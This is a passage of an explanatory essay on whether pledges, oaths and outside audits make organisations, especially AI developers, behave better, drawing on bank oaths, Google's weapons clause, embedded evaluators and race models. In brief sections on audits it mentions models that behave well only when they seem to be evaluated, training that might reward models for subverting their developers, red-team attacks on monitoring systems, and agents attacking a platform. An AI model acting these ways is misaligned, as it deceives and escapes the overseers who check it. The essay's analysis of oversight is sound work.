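The evidence is nevertheless mostly about what people said. Haack and colleagues say they have no direct evidence of change inside any individual bank and cannot tell whether the criticism caused the banks' new language. Specialists hired to apply the principles also have an interest in describing their work as influential. One campaign group complained that a bank had financed 20 projects and turned down 66 without anyone knowing whether those decisions had improved anything. If the complaint is right,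 the banks may have moved from one kind of decoupling to the kind that Bromley and Powell describe.

The two theories lead to opposite advice. Haack and colleagues suggest that easy entry helped because it brought in many banks that critics could then press to do more. They also suggest that critics might do well to tolerate some hypocrisy at first. Someone who expects decoupling to last would demand proof before letting a firm sign. The banks had a permanent critic in BankTrack, a network that campaigners had founded to monitor them. The case for tolerance is weaker where there is no such critic, because a firm can then repeat its aspirations for years without consequences.

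### The Dutch bankers' oath

Professional oaths are meant to influence a company through all of its staff at once. In 2014 economists at the University of Zurich proposed one for bankers. They had found that bank employees were no more dishonest than other people, but that the norms of their occupation encouraged dishonesty (The Local, *Study finds 'banker's oath' could spur honesty*, 2014). In their experiment, bankers cheated more in a coin-tossing game after answering questions about their jobs. Zoe Rahwan and colleagues repeated the experiment with bankers in other regions in 2019 and did not find the effect, so these norms may encourage dishonesty only at some banks.

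The Netherlands already had such an oath. According to *Oath and discipline*, from the Dutch banking association (NVB), the law began requiring it of people who set policy at financial institutions in early 2013 and of every bank employee in January 2015. They swear or promise, among other things, to put the customer's interests at the centre and not to abuse what they know, and they answer personally for breaches of the accompanying code of conduct. The oath is not a voluntary pledge, because the law compels it, but it is one of the few professional oaths that researchers have studied in practice.

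Loonen and Rutgers point out in *Swearing to be a good banker* that the government had no empirical study on which to base the oath. They surveyed bank employees and clients and found little enthusiasm for it. DutchNews.nl's *Bankers must uphold oath of integrity, says finance minister* (2016) reported that the two had questioned 800 bankers, and that employees in particular opposed the oath and knew little about it. But opinions of an oath are weak evidence about its effects, since people may dislike a rule and still follow it.

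In *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, Weitzel and Kirchler (2022) tested how bankers behaved by sending 51 trained auditors, posing as customers, to 201 branches of two Dutch banks. Each auditor asked for advice on buying a car for €8,000 and mentioned having €12,000 in savings. A Dutch budgeting institute recommended that a person in this position keep about €3,800 in reserve, so the customer could pay for the car from savings and still have enough left. A loan would cost the customer interest and fees and earn the bank money. At a third of the branches, the auditor first asked what the bankers' oath was for. At another third, the auditor asked how the bank protected its customers' interests, without mentioning the oath.

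| What the auditor asked first | Advisers who favoured the loan | Advisers who favoured neither option |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% | 4.5% |
| How the bank protects customers' interests | 35.8% | 11.9% |
| What the bankers' oath is for | 29.9% | 17.9% |

The question about the oath reduced the share of advisers who favoured the loan by 16.4 percentage points, a statistically significant drop. The question about customers' interests had no significant effect, and Weitzel and Kirchler infer that the oath does more than bring customers to mind. That inference is shaky, because the two results differ by only about six points, a gap that chance could easily produce with 67 advisers in each group.

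The question about the oath deterred some advisers from pushing the loan, but most of them seem to have become neutral instead of favouring the better option, which was to use the savings. The share who favoured using the savings was 49% without a question and 52% with the question about the oath. The Dutch regulators and policy experts whom Weitzel and Kirchler had asked to predict the results expected the reminders to have a larger effect.

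The law required every adviser to take the oath, so the experiment had no unsworn advisers for comparison and measures only the effect of a reminder. Nearly half of the advisers who weren't reminded put the loan first, which shows how little an oath guarantees when nobody mentions it. Weitzel and Kirchler also cite an earlier study in a Dutch bank, in which ethics training had no detectable effect on advice. For an AI developer, the practical lesson is to bring up the promise just before a decision, for example by printing it on the release approval form.

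The wording of the Dutch oath may also limit its effect. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* tested 21 oaths in a tax game, and the best one cut evasion nearly in half. IESE Insight, a business school's research digest, reports that this oath referred to the specific behaviour, while appeals to morality or social responsibility did surprisingly little. Most of the Dutch oath consists of such appeals, including a promise to work "ethically and with care".

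### Google's promise about weapons

The best-known case in which AI workers obtained a promise from their employer began with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. In March 2018 reporters revealed that Google was helping with it. Several thousand employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, arguing that Google should not be in the business of war and asking for a policy against building warfare technology. About a dozen resigned. On 1 June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019.

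Six days later Pichai published Google's AI Principles, which included a list of applications the company would not pursue. One clause ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people. Pichai added that Google would keep working with governments and the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue. Google had decided to leave Maven before it published the clause, so the protest, not the pledge, ended that work.

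The clause probably did influence Google's decision that October to withdraw from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it could not be sure the contract would fit its AI Principles. It also said it lacked government certifications that parts of the work required, and many observers thought Amazon would win anyway, so the principles may have cost Google less than the size of the contract suggests.

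Google's military work then grew while its principles stayed the same. In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Google, along with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, for JEDI's successor, worth up to $9 billion in total. A general cloud service is not a weapon, so Google could sell one to an army without breaking its promise as written. In May 2024 about 200 people at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, still invoked the principles, arguing in a signed internal letter that military contracts conflicted with them. But staff had less power by then. A month earlier Google had dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

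On 4 February 2025 Google published new AI principles that omitted its earlier list of applications it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained the revision by citing global competition for leadership in AI, and wrote that democracies should lead its development. Google now promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but the new principles do not rule out any category of product.

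The clause lasted for more than six and a half years. It gave Google a reason to pass up at least one bid and gave employees a text to quote. Nobody has publicly identified a weapon that Google would have built without it. It also did not stop the drone project, Maven, which the Pentagon continued with other contractors, including Palantir. Employees had won the clause by threatening to leave, but Google could delete it without their agreement.

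### Pledges and letters by AI workers

An employer cannot delete an employee's personal pledge. In July 2018, a month after Google published its principles, the Future of Life Institute released a pledge on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without a human decision. About 2,400 individuals and more than 160 organisations promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of them. Hassabis and DeepMind both signed. His signature still stood when Google dropped its own, wider clause on weapons in 2025. Dropping that clause did not break the 2018 pledge, because a company can build many kinds of weapon that leave the decision to a person.

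A pledge by individuals restrains a company only if the signers are hard to replace. If a firm has 1,000 engineers, 300 of whom have signed, and needs 20 for a weapons project, it can choose them from the other 700. The pledge has more effect if the signers include the only people with a rare skill, or the executive who has to approve the project. No known study has tracked what work signers later accepted or refused.

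In 2026 the machine-learning researcher Bastian Rieck proposed a broader promise in *A Pledge for Scientists*, reacting to a conference swamped with submissions and to participants' irresponsible use of AI. Most of the text is about honest research. Signers promise to report real findings, admit errors and check what AI tools produce. One sentence, about design, commits them to refuse to build anything that "I believe would do more harm than good". Like a general promise to be responsible, this leaves signers much more room for excuses than a ban on a named weapon does. They also answer only to themselves. Rieck concedes that whether such a pledge works is "very much debatable", but thinks it is probably better than nothing.

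Personal promises cannot achieve every goal. An engineer can refuse to work on a weapon but cannot slow an industry by working slowly, because colleagues and rivals will carry on. In July 2026, employees of leading AI developers tried to influence their industry's speed with an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic then committed to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, and had begun working with them by November.

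The employees may not have changed their leaders' minds. Amodei dates his own work on the risks of AI to 2016, so he may have needed no persuading. A letter can still help a leader who already agrees with it by showing that the staff will support a decision that costs the company money.

### Job candidates as messengers

Amodei also claims that promises spread between companies through recruitment. In his November essay he writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of a responsible practice he calls X. When candidates accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in X after a few candidates say this. He sees this as part of a "Race to the Top", in which competition for staff and customers spreads good practices. By his account, this race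 works best for the leading company, though being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

The mechanism is plausible, because skilled AI researchers are scarce and a rival that loses several of them for the same reason has a motive to remove that reason. But the evidence is Amodei's own report, and his company benefits if people believe it. When he makes the claim, he doesn't name a practice or a rival, or count the cases in which nothing happened. A rival might also ask about X and then do nothing, or adopt X because of a new law or a recent accident. A proper test would compare practices that candidates often mentioned with similar ones they did not, and check which rivals adopted sooner.

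In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this "a cool dynamic" but doubts the candidates' statements, because people who want a job at Anthropic have to fit its culture. They may therefore cite X to please their new employer, which gives a rival a false impression of how much X matters to recruits. Suppose the rival loses 20 candidates and 12 of them cite X, though X was decisive for only four. If the rival adopts X, it can hope to win back only four such people. Once it notices this, it may let X lapse.

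Mowshowitz grants that the effects are usually good, and a useful practice can still help when a rival adopts it because of a misunderstanding. His larger objection is that Anthropic's example also encourages others to race towards more powerful AI, for which the company's best practices are "woefully inadequate".

A rival can also respond to candidates without changing much. Job applicants see a company's public statements and hear from its recruiters, but they rarely see how it trains its models. If they ask for safety testing, the company's easiest response is to announce some. Recruitment is therefore more likely to spread practices that applicants can check from outside, such as publishing test results, than careful design.

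## When is a developer's pledge believable?

Almost any AI company will tell a job applicant that it tests its models carefully, whether or not it does. Economists call such a statement cheap talk, meaning that the speaker loses nothing by making it or by going back on it. Cheap talk can still inform people when speaker and listener want the same thing, as when two friends agree on the phone where to meet. But a careless developer wants customers, regulators and recruits to think it is careful, so it makes the same statements as a careful one, and listeners can learn little from either.

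### How a cost makes a promise credible

Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) examines how people can make others believe a promise that they may later want to break. In one example, a kidnapper loses his nerve and wants to free his victim, but fears that she will go to the police. She would gladly promise silence, but once free she would have good reason to talk. Schelling, an economist, suggested that she confess a damaging secret, or do something shameful in front of the kidnapper, so that he could expose her if she talked. He could then believe her promise and let her go. Similarly, a developer can benefit from giving others a way to hurt it if it breaks its pledge, because they then have more reason to believe it.

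Michael Spence showed in 1973 how a cost can also reveal what someone is like. In his model, employers would pay 2 to a productive worker and 1 to an unproductive one, but they can't tell them apart. Education teaches nothing useful, but each unit costs a productive person 0.5 and an unproductive person 1. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education. A productive person will spend 0.75 to earn an extra 1, but an unproductive person won't, because the same education would cost them 1.5. Employers can therefore use education to identify productive workers.

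In 1997, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways a leader can take on a cost to make a threat of war believable. A leader who sinks costs spends money upfront that they cannot get back, for example by mobilising troops. A leader who ties their hands, for example by making the threat in front of voters, is penalised only if they fail to carry it out. A developer that builds a $50 million testing laboratory has sunk a cost, while one that signs a contract to pay $50 million if it releases an untested model has tied its hands.

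In Fearon's model, leaders did better on average by tying their hands, but they ran a greater risk of war because it became harder to back down. A developer takes a similar risk when it binds itself to a particular test, because researchers may later find the test useless.

OpenAI may have bound itself to some extent when it restructured its business. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), state attorneys general obtained commitments from the company on safety and security decisions, such as how to test and supervise an unreleased model. Breaking these commitments is riskier than breaking a promise in a blog post, because an attorney general can go to court over them.

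### The separating condition

A signal tells careful and careless developers apart when it is worth sending for one group and not for the other. If both gain equally from being believed, this requires that:

cost to a careful developer < benefit of being believed < cost to a careless developer

Suppose that being believed would bring a developer $10 million in contracts, and that an outside audit costs $4 million in staff time. A careful developer accepts the audit and comes out $6 million ahead. A careless developer would also have to spend $16 million fixing the faults the auditors found, for a total of $20 million. It would end up $10 million worse off, so it declines the audit.

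The same audit no longer distinguishes the careful developer from the careless one if the benefit changes. If the benefit is $25 million, the careless developer also gains by accepting, so acceptance doesn't show who was careful beforehand. The public may still be happy with that, since the faults then get fixed. If the benefit is $3 million, neither developer accepts. A company has an unusually large benefit at stake when it is about to sell shares or hopes to prevent a law, so a voluntary step at such a time is weaker evidence than the same step at other times.

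An expensive gesture can also fail to make a pledge believable because it costs every developer the same. If two developers each give $4 million to a safety charity, each still gains a net $6 million by being believed.

### How far a signature should change an observer's mind

Real signals don't perfectly separate careful developers from careless ones, because some careful developers refuse a pledge or audit and some careless ones accept. Suppose 300 of 1,000 developers are careful, so an observer who knows nothing else about a developer should put the chance that it is careful at 30%. Suppose also that 95% of the careful developers and 90% of the careless ones sign a free pledge, while 80% of the careful and 10% of the careless accept a costly audit.

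| | Careful developers who accept | Careless developers who accept | Careful share of those who accept | Careful share of those who refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free pledge | 285 of 300 | 630 of 700 | 285 of 915, or 31% | 15 of 85, or 18% |
| Costly audit | 240 of 300 | 70 of 700 | 240 of 310, or 77% | 60 of 690, or 9% |

Signing the free pledge raises the estimated probability that a developer is careful from 30% to only 31%, while agreeing to the audit raises it to 77%. This is because careful developers are barely more likely than careless ones to sign the pledge, but eight times as likely to agree to the audit.

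Refusing the free pledge is more informative than signing it, since refusal lowers the estimate to 18%. This may be one reason companies sign pledges they don't care about. The audit also makes 70 careless developers look better than they are and 60 careful ones look worse. The careful ones may be small firms that could not spare the staff.

The selection effect makes it hard to tell whether a pledge changed anyone's conduct, but it also makes a signal useful. An observer who only wants to know which developers are careful doesn't need the audit to have changed them. The percentages here are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for any AI pledge.

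### Four kinds of cost

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They combined Fearon's two kinds of cost with two more from the political scientist Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021). Installment costs fall due over time, as when a developer agrees to let others keep verifying how it uses its chips. Reducible costs come at the start, but the developer can recover them through its later actions. One example in the Georgetown report is investment in models whose workings people can interpret. The developer might recover that investment if such models are easier to repair or sell.

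The kind of cost affects when observers get their evidence. A sunk cost provides all the evidence at once and does little to restrain the developer afterwards. Installment costs add evidence with each payment, and observers may notice if the payments stop. When a developer has tied its hands, observers have to judge in advance whether it would suffer for breaking its word.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner's main corporate example is Anthropic's decision to keep its chatbot Claude off the market until another company had released a similarly capable product. They treated the lost time as an installment cost and a sign of restraint. They contrasted this with OpenAI, which published a long account of GPT-4's risks but had earlier set off a rush among its rivals by releasing ChatGPT. Toner was on OpenAI's board when they made this criticism. Delays are also hard to interpret, because outsiders can't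 tell whether a company held a product back for safety or because it wasn't ready.

### What outsiders can check

A sacrifice persuades only people who can tell that the developer has made it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) proposed ten tools for supporting "verifiable claims", statements precise enough for others to test against evidence. All ten exist in some form in 2026, but outsiders can use few of them without the developer's permission.

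| Tool | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Audits by third parties | In use at a few developers, on terms they negotiate |
| Red-team exercises | Common |
| Bounties for bias and safety faults | Common for security faults, rarer for others |
| Sharing of incidents | Public databases exist, but developers still choose much of what to report |
| Audit trails | Developers keep logs, which outsiders see by permission |
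| Interpretability | An active field that cannot yet rule out hidden aims in a model |
| Privacy-preserving machine learning | Available, but little used to check safety claims |
| Secure hardware | Some chips can attest to the software they run, but pledges rarely rely on this |
| Precise measurement of computing power | Possible for developers, while outsiders mostly estimate |
| Computing power for academics | Public programmes exist, far below the scale of leading developers |

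Third-party auditing has changed most. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, once said it had only informal arrangements with developers (quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*). In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum (2025) still called the field "relatively nascent" and said few organisations could do rigorous work. By autumn 2026, METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Its staff had also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and, with help from the research group Redwood Research, another three attacking OpenAI's. They found new weaknesses at both companies.

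How well outsiders can check a design pledge depends mostly on whether they can observe the design's effects in the product. If a developer promises a watermark and supplies a detector, anyone can generate a thousand images and count how many carry the mark. Users can likewise test a pledge that a chatbot will refuse to help with cyberattacks by asking it for that help.

The rewards used in training are much harder to check. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's attempts at tasks and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. Customers see the finished model but not the scores. Suppose a coding model admits that its program failed a test. The developer may have rewarded honest reports, or it may have rewarded only working programs and the model learned honesty from its other training data. The model may also behave well only when it appears to be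 being evaluated. All three explanations fit the same answer, so users cannot determine which reward produced it by questioning the model.

To check a pledge, outsiders would need more than the code that assigns the scores. A large training run combines many tasks and scoring rules, the developer may change them along the way, and a rule can reward something nobody intended. Outsiders would also need recordings of the model's attempts, earlier versions of the model and a good deal of time, and they would have to know that the model they are studying is the one the developer uses or sells. METR's predecessor said it would need to test the final version of GPT-4, and do some further training of its own, to judge the model reliably.

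### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators work inside the company, so they could in principle see all of this. On 12 September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* committed Anthropic to giving a team such access on an "ongoing" basis. The team was to check whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models.

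On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears that details of the architecture will leak, because evaluators may also work for other companies. The six are cut off even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

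Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices, though it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a removal. Other evaluators have weaker rights. Those in the lowest of three tiers, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report.

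The desks and computers for METR's embedded evaluators cost Anthropic almost nothing. The bigger drawbacks are the risks that information will leak and that METR will publish something damaging. The risk of damaging publication is greater for a careless developer, which has more to hide, so accepting embedded evaluators is a better signal than making a donation or publishing a principle. Each exception to the evaluators' access reduces the risk to a careless developer and so weakens the signal.

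Developers choose their own evaluators, which also raises concerns about independence. Donations fund METR, and it takes no payment for its evaluations, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. METR also needs that access for its other research, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

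Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks. But a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR and has no legal obligation to keep the team. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could presumably say so, and the company would look as if it had something to hide. Anthropic is therefore committed to a degree, but only by the risk to its reputation.

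Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects to the comparison because of the group's size. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that six people reading everything an employee can read will use most of their capacity just to keep up, and will leave something unreviewed.

A METR report of 5 November shows how much the public can learn when an outside group examines a developer. METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October, and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and METR conceded that readers have to trust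 its judgement more than would be ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster. He also said the study was separate from the embedded evaluators and had begun well before them. Anthropic let METR publish a worrying conclusion two weeks before its shares began trading, which counts in its favour. The evidence is ambiguous, though, because some investors would welcome news that a company's progress had doubled in speed.

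Even complete access would only give outside testers information. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that testers cannot change companies' behavior without other tools, such as a requirement that companies fix the faults testers find. For example, METR can report that Anthropic broke a promise but cannot force the company to comply.

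### OpenAI's promise to match

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that his company would match Anthropic's commitment, including the employee-like access. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of the terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training encouraged models to work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
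| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | Narrower than METR's own proposal, with a second study still under negotiation |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended | Six weeks, with no publication of results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings made public |

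Several of these terms let assessors do less than an employee could. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo may speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

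Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the terms the article criticises come mostly from the companies' own announcements. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also called the programme a retreat from Altman's promise. They had reason to resent the company but had also worked closely with METR on an earlier outside investigation.

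OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. It also linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI had agreed in the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. Mowshowitz thinks the programme may well satisfy the accord but clearly does not satisfy Altman's pledge. He also points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, the first task in Amodei's description of an embedded evaluator.

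OpenAI's programme is more specific than Anthropic's on one point. Apollo will test the claim that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, and it will have access to training data, intermediate versions of the models and records of how OpenAI intervened in training. Users cannot check this kind of claim about a model's design from outside.

Apollo may still struggle to read enough of this material in four months. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the researchers who investigated them had six days on site. Mother Jones reports that there was so much material that the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

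A company that can choose the topic, the staff and the end date can steer assessors away from its worst problems. A careless developer would have much less to lose from such an audit than from an open-ended one, so under the separating condition, agreeing to it is weaker evidence that the company is careful. It is still stronger evidence than a promise alone, because two of the assessors have published terms that prevent OpenAI from dropping the work unnoticed.

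Apollo has announced its two reports in advance, so outsiders will know if they aren't published. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

### The six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, he said that no safety incident had prompted the delay. He said the company had used the time to reassign staff to protecting and monitoring its systems, and that it had repaired more than 18,000 internal security flaws. Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

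Releasing a model later delays revenue and gives rivals a chance to catch up, so a real delay of this kind could be expensive. The net cost is hard to estimate because Anthropic's researchers did other useful work in the meantime and the company could use its chips for other purposes. It also kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November. Its shares rose by about 10% on the day of the announcement, but an index was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy it, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

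The software blog Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see when it starts. If that is right, a company that had delayed nothing could have made the same announcement. Because a real delay is costly and announcing one is not, the announcement is weak evidence unless someone can check it. Anthropic also decides by itself when the security work is good enough to end the delay.

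The best answer to doubts about a developer's claims comes from a securities filing. On 26 October Anthropic filed its S-1, the document a company must submit before selling shares to the American public. As Tech Trenches notes, Anthropic disclosed there that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to better protect its weights against theft. Because a false statement in an S-1 carries legal liability, the blog's author accepts that Anthropic did change its schedule in some way.

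The place and date of the disclosure also make it more believable. Anthropic listed it among the risks to its business and, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), warned that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. A company has little reason to invent bad news for investors just before selling them shares. If the filing and the essay describe the same delay, as seems likely, Anthropic disclosed it before the original November start date, which makes it harder to argue that the company missed a deadline and thought of a flattering reason afterwards.

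The filing supports a delay of more than a month, but not the exact dates, and Anthropic may have had other reasons for waiting, such as chips that were not yet ready. METR's embedded team could probably see when the run begins. The team is free to publish on the company's practices, so it could confirm the later date without revealing anything about the model.

### The 14-day wait

Amodei announced a second restriction in the same essay. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. The rule is meant to slow a loop in which each model speeds up work on the next. Amodei calls it an experiment and may lengthen the wait, but the law he proposes would require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

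The wait probably delays research only slightly. If a new model lets researchers work 20% faster than the old one, 14 days of work with the old model would take 11.7 days with the new one, so the rule sets them back about 2.3 days. On the same assumption, a 60-day wait would set them back 10 days and a 90-day wait 15 days. The delay would be larger if the new model were a bigger improvement, which is also when the wait would matter most for safety.

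A careless developer would lose about the same 2.3 days as a careful one. The wait is less of a burden for the careful developer only because it can use the time, for example to test the model before relying on it. So the rule does little to distinguish careful developers from careless ones, even if Anthropic follows it perfectly.

Outsiders cannot see whether Anthropic keeps this pledge. A model used only inside the company leaves no public trace, and Tech Trenches notes that the essay names nobody who will check the 14-day period or publish a record of which jobs used the model. The exemption for safety work is also hard to apply, because researchers who use the new model to find errors in the code that scores training tasks may make the next model both more honest and more capable. Anthropic decides whether that counts as safety work, although Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge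 such cases under a law.

The rule is easier to check than the delay because it sets a number of days, while the delay depends on the company's satisfaction with its own security. But Anthropic still decides which models advance the frontier and when their training is complete, and it can end the experiment whenever it likes. It could make the promise checkable with little effort by letting METR publish the date each new model's training ended and the date researchers first used it to improve a successor.

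## Can a developer keep a pledge while its rivals race?

A developer may make a pledge sincerely and still break it when a less careful rival is about to overtake it. Delaying a release by two months for more testing hurts the developer more if a competitor releases its model in the meantime. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when a developer can keep its pledge despite this pressure.

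Suppose two developers each choose to be careful or careless. The points below combine everything a developer cares about, including profit, influence and avoiding disaster.

| | If its rival is careful | If its rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| A careful developer gets | 3 | 1 |
| A careless developer gets | 4 | 2 |

A developer gets one more point by being careless, whatever its rival does. Both therefore end up careless with 2 points each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

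If a developer loses nothing by breaking a pledge, the pledge doesn't change any number in the table. A developer that fully believes its rival's pledge still does better by being careless, because it gets 4 points instead of 3.

A penalty for breaking the pledge can make care the better choice. If a careless developer always loses *P* points, it gets 4 − *P* against a careful rival and 2 − *P* against a careless one. A careful developer gets 3 and 1 in the same situations, so care is better in both when *P* is greater than 1. If outsiders detect only half of all breaches, the average penalty is *P*/2, and *P* has to exceed 2. If they detect one breach in ten, *P* has to exceed 10.

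The penalty also has to apply to both developers. If only one faces it, that developer will be careful and get 1 point, instead of the 2 it would have had without the penalty, while its careless rival gets 4. A developer that expects its rival to be careless therefore loses by accepting the penalty.

A conditional pledge, such as "we will be careful as long as you are", avoids this problem if each developer can see what the other is doing in time to respond. Suppose the race lasts ten months and the developers earn the points in the table every month. If both stay careful, they get 30 points each. If one turns careless at the start and the other takes two months to notice and do the same, the first gets 4 points in each of two months and 2 in each of the other eight. That totals 24, 6 fewer than if both had stayed careful. But if the other developer takes seven months to respond, the first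 gets 34 points, 4 more than if both had stayed careful.

Even quick detection doesn't deter cheating near the end of the race, because a developer that turns careless in the last month faces no later response. If both developers expect this, each has a reason to cheat a little earlier than the other. So a conditional pledge is least reliable when someone is close to building a decisive model, which may also be when carelessness is most dangerous.

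### What the formal models add

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled a more detailed race in *Racing to the precipice* (2013). Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The probability that this AI is safe equals the winner's safety level. If it is unsafe, everyone suffers a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

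Suppose the teams know one another's skill and the leader is ahead of the second team by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win by choosing slightly less than *s* − *d*. Winning is worth about *s* − *d* to the second team and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so it prefers to win if *s* is greater than *d*/*e*. The leader can therefore choose a safety level no higher than *d*/*e* without being undercut. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the leader chooses 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.4, the leader can choose 0.5.

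In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. The danger also grows as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities. This is consistent with the case for observing rivals, because a conditional pledge depends on knowing how careful a rival is, while the model deals with knowing how capable it is. But a developer that opens itself to inspection may reveal both. The model also assumes that the winner takes everything and that teams choose their safety level only once, so it probably exaggerates the danger in a market where several firms can prosper.

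Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield took a less mathematical approach in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They identified five things that make developers more likely to cooperate on safety. One is greater trust between developers. The other four are changes to the payoffs in the table above: a larger gain from mutual care (raising the 3), a smaller loss from being careful alone (raising the 1), a smaller gain from exploiting a careful rival (lowering the 4), and a worse result when everyone is careless (lowering the 2).

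Trust alone doesn't change a developer's best choice in the original game, because being careless scores higher whatever the rival does. But suppose customers avoid unsafe products, so that a careless developer gets only 2.5 points against a careful one. Being careful now scores higher against a careful rival (3 to 2.5), though being careless still scores higher against a careless one (2 to 1). A developer should therefore be careful if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be careful. A pledge that raised its estimate from 50% to 80% would change its decision, even with no penalty for breaking the pledge. The pledge would still have to be believable, because a developer that plans to be careless also gains by convincing its rival to be careful, scoring 2.5 instead of 2.

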